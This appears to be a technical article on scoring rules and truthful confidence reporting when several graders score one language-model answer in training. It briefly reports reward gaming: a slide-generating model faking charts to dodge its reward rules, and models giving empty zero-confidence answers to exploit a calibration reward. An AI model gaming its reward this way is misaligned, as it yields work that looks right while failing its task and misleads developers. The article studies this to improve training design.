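# Truthful reporting when one answer is scored by several graders with conflicting rules

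## One answer, several graders

In the last stage of training a language model, a grader scores the model's answers to prompts, and the training procedure makes high-scoring answers more likely. The grader can be a person, a program or another AI model, and developers now commonly apply several to the same answer, each with its own rule. An answer that scores well under one rule can lose points under another. Because the model gives only one answer, training pushes it towards some compromise, which may differ from the model's own best estimate. Statisticians have studied the single-grader version of this problem since the early 1950s, and atmospheric scientists, who have to judge weather forecasts, developed much of the method.

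Suppose a model is asked why a patient has sudden pain in the side, and it puts the probability of a ureteric stone (a kidney stone that has moved into the tube to the bladder) at 70%. Three graders score the same answer. The first is an automatic checker, which compares the diagnosis with an answer key. The second is a reward model, which is trained on human or AI preferences, in this case those of human raters, to score another model's answers. The third is a rubric judge, a language model that scores the answer against a list of weighted criteria. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) gives instructions for writing such lists, with ureteric stones as an example. A critical fact or safety check has a weight of 5, a helpful touch of style 1 or 2, and a common mistake −1 or −2. One sample style criterion rewards the answer for stating "The final answer is (B)" or something similar.

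The model could write "probably a stone, about 70%" or "this is a stone". The checker may well mark both as correct. Raters might find the second answer more convincing or more reckless, and a rubric that awards a point for a definite final answer gives the second a slight advantage.

### Report, belief and score

The *report* is the single answer the agent gives, whether a probability, a number, a choice or a text. The *belief* is the set of probabilities the agent assigns to the possible outcomes. A *truthful report* states that belief, or the requested summary of it. These definitions also cover reports in words, as long as someone can infer a probability from them. In *Aligned Textual Scoring Rules*, for example, Lu, Wu and colleagues (2025) treat "likely correct" in a review of a student's homework as a probability of 70%.

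A truthful report matches what the model believes, even if that belief is inaccurate. Suppose a model believes there is a 70% chance that a patient has a stone, but only 40% of patients with these symptoms turn out to have one. If the model reports 70%, it is truthful but badly informed. Reporting 95% instead would be untruthful, even though 95% is closer to the outcome whenever the patient does have a stone.

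A *scoring rule* is a function S(r, y) that turns a report r and an outcome y into a score, with higher scores better. Let y be 1 if the patient has a stone and 0 if not. The agent answers before it knows y, so it weighs the possible scores by its belief. If it believes the probability of a stone is 0.7, the *expected score* of report r is 0.7 × S(r, 1) + 0.3 × S(r, 0). Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, call a rule *proper* if no report has a higher expected score than the truthful one, and *strictly proper* if every other report has a lower one.

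The best-known strictly proper rule is the Brier score, S(r, y) = −(y − r)². For a belief of 0.7 the expected score is

−0.7(1 − r)² − 0.3r² = −(r − 0.7)² − 0.21.

The 0.21 stays the same whatever the agent reports. The squared term costs nothing at r = 0.7 and something everywhere else, so the agent does best to report 0.7. The same algebra works for any belief. (Conventions vary. Gneiting and Raftery add up the squared errors for both outcomes, which doubles the score, and Kleinberg, Paes Leme and colleagues (2023), in *U-Calibration*, write the rule as a penalty to minimize. Neither choice moves the best report.)

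The linear score is the probability the agent gave to whatever happened, which is r if the patient has a stone and 1 − r if not. With a belief of 70%, the agent's expected score is 0.7r + 0.3(1 − r) = 0.3 + 0.4r. This is highest at r = 1, so the agent reports certainty. Brehmer and Gneiting (2018), in *Properization*, give the general result for the equivalent penalty |y − r|: the best report is 1 for any belief of at least one half, and 0 for any belief below it.

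The zero-one score falls between these two. It gives 1 if the outcome the agent rated more likely happens and 0 otherwise. It is proper, because the truthful report does as well as any other, but not strictly proper, because many untruthful reports do equally well. An answer key that checks only the named diagnosis works the same way. It gives the agent a reason to name the most likely diagnosis, but no reason to be honest about how likely that diagnosis is.

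| Report | Expected Brier score | Expected linear score | Expected zero-one score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −0.25 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.7 (truthful) | −0.21 | 0.58 | 0.70 |
| 0.9 | −0.25 | 0.66 | 0.70 |
| 1.0 | −0.30 | 0.70 | 0.70 |

The graders that developers use are rarely guaranteed to be proper. Lu and colleagues worked with two plausible ways of grading students' reviews of each other's homework, and neither is proper. One is the instructor's own score, and the other is the score of a language model that compares the student's review with the instructor's.

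### From several scores to one

Training requires a single number, so the graders' scores must be combined by an *aggregation rule*, a formula that produces the one score the agent maximizes. The usual choice is a weighted sum, such as half the checker's score plus a quarter each of the reward model's and the rubric judge's. A stricter rule takes the lowest score. A gate makes one score conditional on another, for example by counting the rubric points only if the diagnosis matches the key. A lottery picks one grader at random for each answer and uses only that grader's score.

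An agent that maximizes its expected score has the same best report under the lottery as under the weighted sum. If grader i is chosen with probability wᵢ, the agent's expected score is the sum of wᵢ × E[Sᵢ(r, y)]. Because expectations add, this equals the expected value of the weighted sum with weights wᵢ, so every report has the same expected score under both arrangements.

If the lottery picks the Brier score or the linear score with equal chances, an agent with a belief of 0.7 has an expected score of half of −(r − 0.7)² − 0.21 plus half of 0.3 + 0.4r. This is highest at r = 0.9, so the agent reports 0.9, which it would not do under either score alone. It would also report 0.9 if it were scored by a plain average of the two.

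The equivalence holds only if the agent does not know which grader it will face, the draw does not depend on the report or the outcome, and the agent cares only about its expected score. An agent that can guess the grader will report 0.7 to one and 1 to the other. This can happen in systems that assign graders by type of task. In *AgentOmnia* (2026), for example, a router uses the data attached to each task to send the model's work to a rule-based check, a rubric judge or both. If a model can recognize the type of task from the prompt, it faces a separate grader for each type instead of a lottery. A lottery also makes individual scores more variable, and a risk-averse agent would take that into account.

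### How a policy learns from a reward

In training, the score is called the *reward*, and the model being trained is called the *policy*. The policy is a probability distribution over answers to each prompt, and training shifts probability towards answers with high rewards.

A widely used method is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). For each prompt the policy writes a group of answers; Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, used eight per prompt when they trained a small model on medical and scientific questions. The graders score each answer and the aggregation rule reduces the scores to one reward. The procedure then compares each reward with the others in the group. In the notation of Li, Woo and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Reward Hacking*, an answer with reward rᵢ gets the advantage

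Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group) / (standard deviation of the group).

A positive advantage makes that answer more likely, and a negative one makes it less likely. If all eight answers earn the same reward, the group provides no training signal. Some developers leave out the division. For example, the training objective for agent tasks in *GLM-5* (2026), the report on a large Chinese model, subtracts only the group's mean.

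When several rewards are summed, dividing by the spread can give the policy the same push for satisfying one grader as for satisfying two. *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two answers and two yes-or-no rewards. If one answer earns a total of 0 and the other earns 1, the advantages are −0.71 and +0.71. They are the same if the second answer earns both rewards, for a total of 2. The division also means that a lottery over graders and a weighted sum no longer give exactly the same training signal, even though they give an ideal agent the same incentive.

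Trained models differ in other ways from the ideal agent in the theory of scoring rules, which has a definite belief, works out the expected score of every possible report and gives the best one. GRPO compares only the answers that the policy writes, so a report that never appears in a group is never rewarded. Training objectives often subtract a penalty for drifting away from the starting model, as in *Judging the Judges*. Liu, Dong and colleagues found that when one reward is much easier to earn than the others, the policy often optimizes the easy one regardless of the weights. The best report under a combined score is therefore a good guide to the direction of training, but a weaker guide to what a particular model will report once trained.

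Training does push a model toward what its grader rewards. Liu, Harrington and colleagues kept the rubrics fixed and changed only the judge that supplied the rewards. The model scored 0.257 on HealthBench, a test of medical answers, before training and between 0.296 and 0.339 after it, depending on which of five judges was used, so the choice of judge mattered about as much as whether to train at all. *CogEvol* (2026), a system that generates teaching slides, went through five versions of the rule-based part of its reward because the model kept finding ways around the current one. At one point it was faking charts out of styled text to avoid the rules for charts.

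### What developers combine today

According to OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest*, a model's main answer is judged on "correctness, style, helpfulness, compliance, safety, and more", and all of these signals feed into training. Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026), also at OpenAI, include honesty in a similar list, alongside completeness and style. When honesty is only one of several criteria, an answer that loses reward for dishonesty can make it up on the others.

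Adding the rewards up is the standard approach, according to Liu, Dong and colleagues, but the weights vary widely. *CogEvol* gives a weight of 0.6 to a model that judges the slides and 0.4 to a rule engine that checks the layout. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), which trains models to predict how a software environment will respond to an action, combines a rubric judge with an exact check, weighted nine to one in the judge's favor. The judge rates five qualities from 1 to 5, and its score is the average times five. The check, which exists for only part of the data, gives 0 or 25. It is meant as an objective anchor against *reward hacking*, where a policy raises the measured reward while the thing the reward was meant to measure gets worse. With these weights, passing the check adds only as much reward as an increase of a little over half a point in the judge's average rating.

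*V-Rubrics* (2026), which trains models to describe images faithfully, uses a gate. One confirmed violation of a "pitfall" criterion cancels the credit for both the final answer and the rest of the rubric.

Other developers divide the graders by task or by stage. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) uses rule-based checkers for logic, code and instruction following, and model-based verifiers for science questions. For tasks with no checkable answer, a reward model compares each response with a fixed reference and penalizes excessive length. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) applies the graders in sequence, starting with checkable rewards and ending with a separate human feedback stage. The balance between graders then depends on how much each stage changes the policy, rather than on weights set by a formula.

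*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) goes furthest in merging the roles of answering and grading. The developers use rules or test cases to grade tasks with checkable answers. For other tasks, they have replaced the conventional reward model, which outputs only a number, with the policy network itself, which grades answers using rubrics. Training improves both its answers and its grading. The developers also apply length penalties, which differ between the model's fast and slow reasoning modes.

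It is hard to say how typical these recipes are. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) finds rubric-like criteria in the training or data pipelines of Kimi K2, GLM-5, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-V4, but notes that developers often document them only in part. Li and colleagues describe the combining step as an engineering choice that teams tune for each project, on the assumption that some setting will work.

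### Where the graders conflict

Graders can differ in strictness, scale or how finely they grade and still all give the same report the best score. Using several graders becomes a problem when the report that scores best with one does not score best with another.

Graders can conflict because they reward different *summaries* of the same belief. A summary is a single feature of a probability distribution, such as its mean or median. Suppose the patient asks how many days the stone will take to pass. Most stones might pass in a week or two and a few take much longer, so the mean is well above the median. If one grader rewards the mean and another rewards the median, the agent can't give both the number they reward, even though each number would be an honest answer to some question.

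The graders may also check the report against different versions of the truth. The answer key might be based on a scan, the reward model on what raters found plausible without a scan, and the rubric on a reference answer that another model wrote. If these disagree about whether the patient has a stone, even a proper scoring rule pulls the report away from the model's belief when it is applied to the wrong version.

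A grader may also reward something unrelated to the outcome, such as brevity, speed, format or a pleasant tone. The usual term for this is *auxiliary reward*. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) mentions style, consistency and length as things developers may want to reward besides correctness. In the medical case, a brevity bonus is enough to cause a conflict. "It is a stone" is shorter than an answer that also gives the 70% and other possible causes of the pain, so the bonus rewards the model for leaving out the uncertainty.

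## When several scoring rules still reward the truth

Graders can apply very different formulas to a report without conflicting. Suppose one grader in the kidney-stone case applies the Brier score to the model's stated probability, r, and another applies the *logarithmic score*, which is ln r if the patient has a stone and ln(1 − r) if not. A report of 99% for a patient with no stone loses 0.98 points under the Brier score and 4.6 under the logarithmic score. But both rules are strictly proper, so a model that believes a stone is 70% likely does best under each rule, and therefore under their sum, by reporting 70%.

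### Adding proper rules

The general result takes a few lines to prove. Let the graders use proper rules S₁, S₂ and so on, and let training add up their scores with positive weights w₁, w₂ and so on. Write p for the agent's belief and r for any other report. Because each rule is proper,

E[Sᵢ(p, y)] ≥ E[Sᵢ(r, y)],

where the agent works out both expected values from its belief p. Multiplying both sides by a positive weight keeps the inequality pointing the same way, and so does adding the inequalities for all the graders:

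Σ wᵢ E[Sᵢ(p, y)] ≥ Σ wᵢ E[Sᵢ(r, y)].

The left side is the expected total for the truthful report and the right side is the expected total for r, so the weighted sum is proper. If at least one rule is strictly proper, its inequality is strict, so the weighted sum is strictly proper too.

*When Are Scoring Rules Proper?* (2022) gives a similar proof for two rules. The idea is as old as proper scoring rules, according to *Proper Scoring Rules for Multivariate Probabilistic Forecasts based on Aggregation and Transformation* (2024). *Calibration Scoring Rules for Practical Prediction Training* (2018), a guide for human forecasters, warns that the rules must agree on whether higher or lower scores are better.

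The weights don't affect the best report. If a team changes the weights on two strictly proper graders from 60/40 to 90/10, the agent should still report its belief. Adding a grader that is only weakly proper, such as the zero-one score, to a Brier score doesn't change the best report either. The same is true of adding a grader that ignores the stated probability. *AlphaBet* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trained a forecasting model on a proper score plus penalties for badly formatted output. A well-formatted forecast incurs no penalty whatever its probabilities are, so the penalties don't change the best forecast.

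The proof relies on five premises:

- Each rule is proper, which excludes the linear score.
- All the rules concern the same quantity, and not, say, the mean of a belief for one grader and the median for another.
- All the rules use the same outcome, so that one belief determines every expected score.
- The training procedure adds the scores, with positive weights.
- The agent maximizes the expected total.

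Even when all five hold, the graders agree only about the best report. They can still rank two imperfect reports differently, and *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (2023) notes that this is not uncommon in practice. Suppose the true probability is 10%, and one model reports 1% while another reports 25%. The 1% report has the better expected Brier score, but the 25% report has the better expected logarithmic score. This matters in training, where the policy may not write the ideal report.

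### Curvature and the pull towards the truth

For a yes-or-no outcome, proper rules have a common form, apart from some technical exceptions:

S(r, y) = G(r) + G′(r)(y − r).

Here G is a convex function, meaning that its graph never bends downwards, and G′ is its slope. Replacing y with the belief p gives the expected score, G(r) + G′(r)(p − r). This is the height, at p, of the straight line that touches the graph of G at r. Because G is convex, this line never rises above the graph, so the expected score can't exceed G(p), which is what an agent expects to score when it truthfully reports r = p.

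Conversely, if a scoring rule is proper, a truthful agent's expected score is convex in p. Under any scoring rule, the expected score of a fixed report is a straight line in p. Under a proper rule, a truthful agent always gets the highest of these lines, and the maximum of a collection of straight lines is convex. Frongillo and Kash (2022), in *General Truthfulness Characterizations Via Convex Analysis*, use this reasoning to prove a much more general version, which also covers auctions and other mechanisms.

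For the Brier score, G(r) = r² − r. For the logarithmic score, G(r) = r ln r + (1 − r) ln(1 − r). What matters for training is how fast the expected score changes as the report moves, and differentiating the expression above gives

G″(r)(p − r).

The first factor, G″(r), is the curvature of G, and measures how strongly the rule pulls the report towards the truth at that point. The second factor is the distance from the report to the belief. The Brier score has a curvature of 2 everywhere. The logarithmic score has a curvature of 1/(r(1 − r)), so it pulls hardest on reports that are close to certain. Its curvature is 4 at a report of 50%, about 11 at 90% and about 101 at 99%.

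When rules are added, their weighted curvatures also add, so a second proper grader strengthens the incentive to report truthfully. Curvature also determines how well a rule limits the distortion from a grader that rewards a different report. When the Brier score was averaged with the linear score, the best report for a belief of 0.7 was 0.9. With the logarithmic score instead of the Brier score, the best report is about 0.77.

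There is another way to read the curvature. Imagine a doctor who orders a scan only if the reported probability of a stone is above some threshold. A rule that scores only this decision is proper, but not strictly, since all that matters is which side of the threshold the report falls on. *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* describes a result from 1989 by the statistician Mark Schervish: every proper rule is a mixture of these single-threshold rules, and the curvature at each threshold is its weight in the mixture. The Brier score weights all thresholds equally, while the logarithmic score gives most weight to those near 0 and 1. In this sense a single Brier score is already a panel of graders, whose scores have been added up. (A related family of single-threshold rules helped Kleinberg and colleagues study forecasts that do well under every bounded proper rule at once.)

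### Why the scores have to be added

Taking the lowest score looks like a cautious alternative to adding, because no grader's complaint can be outvoted. But it can break truthfulness even when every grader is strictly proper. Consider two graders with the scores

A = −(y − r)² and B = −2(y − r)² + 0.25.

B is twice the Brier score plus a constant. Under either rule alone, the truthful report is best. B is lower than A when the report is more than 0.5 from the outcome, and higher when it is less than 0.5 away.

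Suppose the agent reports some r above 0.5. If the outcome is yes, the report is close and A sets the score. If the outcome is no, the report is far off and B sets it, with its doubled penalty. The expected score is

−p(1 − r)² + (1 − p)(0.25 − 2r²),

which is highest at r = p/(2 − p). An agent with a belief of 0.8 should therefore report 0.667. Its expected score is then about −0.217, compared with −0.238 for the truthful report. The formula gives reports above 0.5 only for beliefs above 2/3. By symmetry, the agent reports something below 0.5 only if its belief is below 1/3. For every belief from 1/3 to 2/3 the best report is exactly 0.5, so a reader who sees "50%" can't tell whether the agent leans one way or the other.

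Taking the higher score has the opposite effect, and a belief of 0.8 becomes a report of about 0.89.

The problem comes from taking the lowest score after the outcome is known, because the agent is then scored by one rule when it is right and another when it is wrong. If a developer could instead calculate each grader's expected score and take the lowest, the truthful report would still be best, since it maximizes every expected score. But training usually provides only one outcome per question, so the developer takes the minimum of the actual scores. A later section discusses whether the minimum rule helps in training for other reasons.

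The example also depends on the constant of 0.25. Without it, the minimum would always be B. Adding a constant to one score doesn't change which report maximizes the sum, but it can change which report maximizes the minimum. Developers can therefore ignore where each grader sets its zero point if they add the scores, but not if they take the minimum.

### Rewarding the answer and the confidence

In the examples so far, the agent reports a probability for an event it can't influence. A language model usually also chooses the answer, so it influences whether that answer is correct. Under a Brier score alone, a model that answers "stone" with an honest confidence of 70% expects to lose 0.21 points. If it gives an answer that is certainly wrong and states a confidence of zero, it loses nothing.

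Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, deal with this by adding a reward for correctness. In their method, RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards), the model reasons about a question and then gives an answer and a confidence q between 0 and 1. The reward is

c − (q − c)²,

where c is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if not.

For any given answer, the correctness reward doesn't depend on the model's stated confidence q, so the sum theorem applies and the best q is the model's belief p that the answer is right. The choice between answers, which the theorem doesn't cover, depends on the expected total when q = p. The expected correctness reward is then p and the expected Brier score is −p(1 − p), so the total is p². Since p² rises with p, the model maximizes its expected total by giving the answer it considers most likely to be right and stating its real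 confidence in it.

The logarithmic score is just as proper but does not work the same way. With it, the expected reward is p + p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p), which is negative for low values of p.

| Chance that the answer is right | Brier score alone | Correctness plus Brier score | Correctness plus logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | −0.21 | 0.49 | 0.09 |
| 50% | −0.25 | 0.25 | −0.19 |
| 20% | −0.16 | 0.04 | −0.30 |
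| 0%, and labelled so | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With the logarithmic score, if a model's best answer has less than about a 65% chance of being right, the model has a higher expected reward for giving an answer that is sure to be wrong and stating zero confidence in it. The stated confidence is still truthful, but the answer is useless.

Raising the correctness reward lowers the threshold but does not remove it. Damani and colleagues proved that a fixed correctness reward works only if it is at least as large as the most the calibration score can favor a wrong answer over a right one at the same stated confidence. For the Brier score, that maximum is 1, which equals RLCR's correctness reward. For the logarithmic score, there is no maximum, because the penalty for a correct answer grows without limit as the stated confidence approaches zero.

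Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, extended the result to rewards in which the bonus for a correct answer can depend on the stated confidence. Let f(q) be the reward for a correct answer with confidence q, and g(q) the reward for a wrong one. If the combined reward is proper, the best expected reward rises with p, the probability that the answer is correct, at the rate f(p) − g(p). The model therefore never gains by choosing a worse answer if a correct answer earns at least as much reward as a wrong one at every confidence level. Because the best expected reward is convex in p, the gap between f and g never shrinks as confidence rises, so it is enough to check this condition at confidence close to zero.

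RLCR only just passes this test, because correct and wrong answers both earn 0 when the stated confidence is zero. In *The Confidence Dichotomy*, Xuan, Zeng and colleagues (2026) worried that this could make learning sensitive to the training data. They tried cutting the weight on the Brier term to one third, so that a correct answer with zero confidence earns 2/3. They also designed a reward that gives every correct answer at least 1 and every wrong answer at most 0.

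Separate work on when a model should decline to answer led to the same reward. For a threshold t, a correct answer earns 1 − t, a wrong answer loses t, and declining earns 0, so a model gains by answering only if its chance of being right is above t. If the model states a single confidence q, it can be scored as answering at every threshold below q. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, averaged such rewards over thresholds and found that one choice of weights gives correctness plus the Brier score. With equal weights, the RLCR reward is exactly twice the answer-or-decline score summed over all thresholds from 0 to 1. For a correct answer, the sum from 0 to q is q − q²/2, and doubling it gives 1 − (1 − q)². Tan and colleagues proved that every reward that meets their conditions is a weighted combination of this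 kind plus fixed amounts for right and wrong answers, where the amount for right answers is at least as large as the amount for wrong ones.

### What happened in training

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which require the model to combine facts from several paragraphs. They removed one or both of the relevant paragraphs from two thirds of the questions so the model would often have good reason to be unsure. They measured *expected calibration error*, which sorts answers into groups by stated confidence and averages the gap between each group's confidence and its accuracy.

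The model trained with RLCR answered 62.1% of the HotpotQA test questions correctly and a model trained on correctness alone answered 63.0%, but their calibration errors were 0.03 and 0.37. In a separate experiment on mathematics, the RLCR model had an accuracy of 72.7% and a calibration error of 0.10, while the correctness-only model had an accuracy of 72.9% and an error of 0.26. The correctness-only model gave nearly all its answers a confidence of 90% or more, and nothing in its reward discouraged this. Asking it to analyze its uncertainty before stating a confidence reduced its error on HotpotQA only to 0.34, so most of the improvement seems to come from the reward, not the prompt.

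The advantage was smaller on unfamiliar material. On six other sets of questions, the HotpotQA-trained RLCR model had an average calibration error of 0.21, compared with 0.46 for the correctness-only model and 0.40 for the model before training. It also sometimes gave high confidence to contradictory answers, which no coherent belief would allow. Calibration is only indirect evidence of truthfulness as defined here, because it compares the model's stated confidence with how often the model is right, and nobody observes the model's belief.

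The correctness term was necessary. When Damani and colleagues trained on the Brier score alone, accuracy fell to 0% because the model learned to give empty or trivial answers with zero confidence. They also built a toy task in which the model had to guess the next draw from five options after seeing at most five earlier draws. The model was right 34.4% of the time with the Brier score in the combined reward, but with the logarithmic score it gave up on almost every question and was never right. On HotpotQA, though, the logarithmic version reached 59.5% accuracy.

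Tan and colleagues did find the collapse on ordinary datasets. They trained a smaller model, Qwen2.5-3B, on several rewards and sorted the test questions by difficulty. The accuracies below are for their version of HotpotQA with missing paragraphs and for DeepMath, a set of hard mathematics problems. The second column gives the chance of being right below which a deliberately wrong answer gets a higher reward on average.

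| Reward | Threshold in theory | HotpotQA, easy | HotpotQA, hard | DeepMath, easy | DeepMath, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | none | 62.7% | 21.0% | 53.1% | 41.9% |
| Plus Brier score | none | 63.2% | 20.3% | 51.1% | 39.8% |
| Plus doubled Brier score | 50% | 53.0% | 9.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Plus logarithmic score | 65% | 20.2% | 2.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Plus logarithmic score × 0.19 | about 1% | 62.7% | 20.9% | 53.3% | 42.6% |

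The pattern fits the theory well. The doubled Brier score did less damage than the logarithmic score, and on HotpotQA both eliminated a larger share of the correct answers on hard questions than on easy ones. This difference may also help explain why Damani and colleagues saw no collapse there, since their test questions came with both relevant paragraphs. They suspected that collapse depends on the data and model size. Such a selective loss would be easy to miss in an overall accuracy figure, especially if training was improving the model in other ways.

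However, meeting the conditions did not guarantee good results. One reward that satisfies them all, a hybrid of the Brier and logarithmic scores, cut accuracy on easy DeepMath questions to 33.1%. Tan and colleagues also compared rewards that share the same best report but penalize overconfidence and underconfidence to different degrees. Models trained on them tended to err in the direction with the lighter penalty. So the shape of a proper rule matters in practice, even though it makes no difference to an ideal agent.

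Lee and Lee (2026), in *RL-ARC*, reran RLCR on mathematics and found a larger drop in accuracy. Qwen2.5-7B scored 54.8% with RLCR and 56.9% when rewarded for correctness alone, and a version of Llama-8B scored 52.1% and 59.5%, respectively. RLCR improved calibration in both cases. In their own method, the model also states its confidence in its reasoning, separately from its confidence in the answer. When the answer is right, the model loses reward for any gap between the two confidences, and when it is wrong, the model loses reward for confidence in its reasoning. This raised accuracy to 56.5% for Qwen and 56.7% for Llama, recovering much of the loss, and further reduced calibration error.

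In theory, though, the extra term removes the guarantee of truthfulness. If both of its penalties had a weight of 1, a model that believed its answer had a 70% chance of being right would do best to state a confidence of about 58%. The better calibration that Lee and Lee measured may partly come from this effect lowering the stated confidence of models that started out overconfident.

### When training does not maximize the total

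The last premise of the sum theorem is that the agent maximizes the expected total. GRPO violates this premise by dividing by the spread of the group's rewards. In a forecasting task, all the reports in a group are scored against the same outcome, and the spread depends on that outcome.

Suppose the policy's reports cluster around 0.7. Under any smooth proper rule, a small change in the report then moves the score 7/3 times as much when the outcome is no as when it is yes. Dividing by the spread cancels this difference, which removes much of the extra penalty for overconfidence. If the true probability is 0.7, the update pushes the reports towards about 0.84. The distortion is larger there, and the reports keep moving towards certainty.

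Bereket and Leskovec (2025), in *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, observed this in simulated data with known probabilities. They rewarded a minimal model with the logarithmic score, and standard GRPO drove it to the highest available report whenever the true probability was above one half, and to the lowest whenever it was below. Its calibration error was 0.239, compared with 0.002 without the division. They then trained Qwen3-4B to predict the results of gene-editing experiments, and the error was 0.292 with the division and 0.036 without it. Accuracy barely changed in either experiment, so a developer who tracked only accuracy would not have noticed the miscalibration.

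Ye and colleagues showed that, with more than two outcomes, the division can also flatten the forecast or shift probability from one outcome to another. In their experiments on GLM-4.5-Air, a larger model, the division made the probabilities worse but left accuracy in picking the most likely outcome largely unchanged. Damani and colleagues had dropped the division in their RLCR experiments, and so had Tan and colleagues.

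Removing it does not ensure that training finds the best report, since GRPO still learns only from what the policy writes. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) points out that this applies to stated confidence too. A model that always writes "95%" never learns that "60%" would have scored higher. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (2026) argues that even when a scoring rule is optimal in theory, a model may not reach the behavior it rewards if the model learns in small steps while a penalty keeps it close to its starting point. For instance, if a model that is allowed to decline does so in every response in a group, that group provides no training signal for attempting an answer.

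## Graders that ask for different summaries of the same belief

The proof about adding proper rules assumed that every grader scores the same quantity. This is easy to arrange for a yes-or-no question, because a single probability describes the model's whole belief. It is harder when the patient asks how long the stone will take to pass, because one grader may reward reporting the mean of the model's belief and another the median.

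### Matching a score to a summary

Error measures are usually penalties, so for numerical reports S(x, y) will be the penalty for reporting x when the outcome is y, and lower is better. In *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts*, Gneiting (2010) calls such a score *consistent* for a summary if reporting that summary gives the lowest expected penalty whatever the agent believes, and *strictly consistent* if every other report has a higher expected penalty. Consistency is the equivalent of properness for summaries.

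Squared error is strictly consistent for the mean. If the agent's belief has mean m, then

E[(x − Y)²] = (x − m)² + the variance of Y,

and only the first term depends on the report. For absolute error, |x − y|, write F(x) for the probability that the outcome is at or below x. Raising the report slightly adds to the penalty when the outcome is below it and reduces the penalty when the outcome is above it, so the expected penalty changes at the rate F(x) − (1 − F(x)) = 2F(x) − 1. This is zero when F(x) is one half, so the best report is the median.

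Many other scores have the same best reports. Under mild conditions, a score is consistent for the mean exactly when it has the form φ(y) − φ(x) − φ′(x)(y − x) for some convex function φ. This is the last section's formula for proper rules, written as a penalty. Graders can use quite different functions φ and still have the mean as their best report, and the mean is then also the best report for the sum of their scores.

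Statisticians call a summary *elicitable* if at least one score is strictly consistent for it. Kent Osband showed that if an elicitable summary has the same value for two beliefs, it must have that value for every mixture of them. *Coherence and elicitability* (Ziegel, 2013) gives a short proof. The expected penalty of a report under a mixture is a weighted average of its expected penalties under the two beliefs, so a report that is best under both beliefs is also best under the mixture. Many summaries fail this test and therefore have no strictly consistent score.

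The variance fails this test. An agent that is certain the stone will take 5 days has a variance of 0, and so does one that is certain it will take 15, but an agent that thinks the two equally likely has a variance of 25. Therefore, no score can make the variance the best single-number report for every belief. Expected shortfall, the average loss in the worst few percent of cases, also fails. This was a problem for banking regulators, who were considering it as their standard measure of risk when Ziegel wrote. A developer can still write a rubric item for one of these quantities, but any score for it will reward a different report for at least some beliefs.

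### One belief, four best reports

Gneiting used a simulation to show how much the choice of score matters. Three forecasters predict the daily value of a volatile asset. Each day's value is the square of a normally distributed variable with mean zero and variance σ², so the value has mean σ². The variance changes daily, rising after a large movement, and averages 1 in the long run.

The statistician knows the process and reports σ² each day. The optimist always reports 5 and the pessimist always reports 0.05. Gneiting scored all three over 100,000 days with four common measures: squared error, absolute error, absolute percentage error (the size of the miss divided by the outcome) and relative error (the size of the miss divided by the report). A fourth forecaster, "Mr. Bayes", also knows the process but gives the best report for each measure.

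| | Squared error | Absolute error | Absolute percentage error | Relative error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statistician | 5.07 | 0.97 | 258,000 | 0.97 |
| Optimist | 22.73 | 4.35 | 1,396,000 | 0.87 |
| Pessimist | 7.61 | 0.96 | 14,000 | 19.24 |
| Mr. Bayes | 5.07 | 0.86 | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| Mr. Bayes's report | σ² | 0.455σ² | almost 0 | 2.366σ² |

Among the first three, the statistician wins only under squared error. The pessimist, who knows nothing about the day's conditions, wins narrowly under absolute error and easily under percentage error. The optimist wins under relative error.

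The last row explains the reversals. The distribution is skewed, with many small values and a few large ones, so its median is less than half its mean. Percentage error divides by the outcome, so any sizeable report gets an enormous penalty on days when the asset is worth almost nothing. A report close to zero is never wrong by more than about 100%, so Mr. Bayes reports 0.0000000001. Relative error divides by the report, which reduces the penalty for high reports. On a day when σ² is 1, the same belief leads to a report of 1, 0.455, almost nothing or 2.366, depending on the measure.

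Researchers often apply several of these measures to the same forecasts. Gneiting counted 32 papers that scored forecasts in the 2008 volume of the *International Journal of Forecasting*. Squared error appeared in 21 of them, absolute error in 10, percentage error in 8 and other measures in 4. These add up to 43, so some papers used more than one measure.

### The best report when measures are added

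Suppose one grader applies squared error and another applies absolute error with a weight of λ. The total penalty is (x − y)² + λ|x − y|. Adding the two rates of change and setting the result to zero gives the condition for the best report:

2(x − m) + λ(2F(x) − 1) = 0.

The first term is zero at the mean and the second at the median. If these differ, the best report lies between them.

For the kidney stone, let the model's belief be an exponential distribution with a mean of one week. Most of the probability is on short times, with a long tail, and the median is 0.693 weeks. Since F(x) = 1 − e⁻ˣ, the condition becomes

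2(x − 1) + λ(1 − 2e⁻ˣ) = 0.

The best report is about 0.905 weeks with λ = 1 and about 0.80 weeks with λ = 4, and neither is the mean or the median. The best report here depends on the weights, unlike in the last section, which combined different proper rules for one probability.

The best report also depends on the units. Switching from weeks to days multiplies the squared error by 49 and the absolute error by 7. If the developer keeps λ at 1, the best report moves from 6.3 days to 6.9 days, even though the belief hasn't changed.

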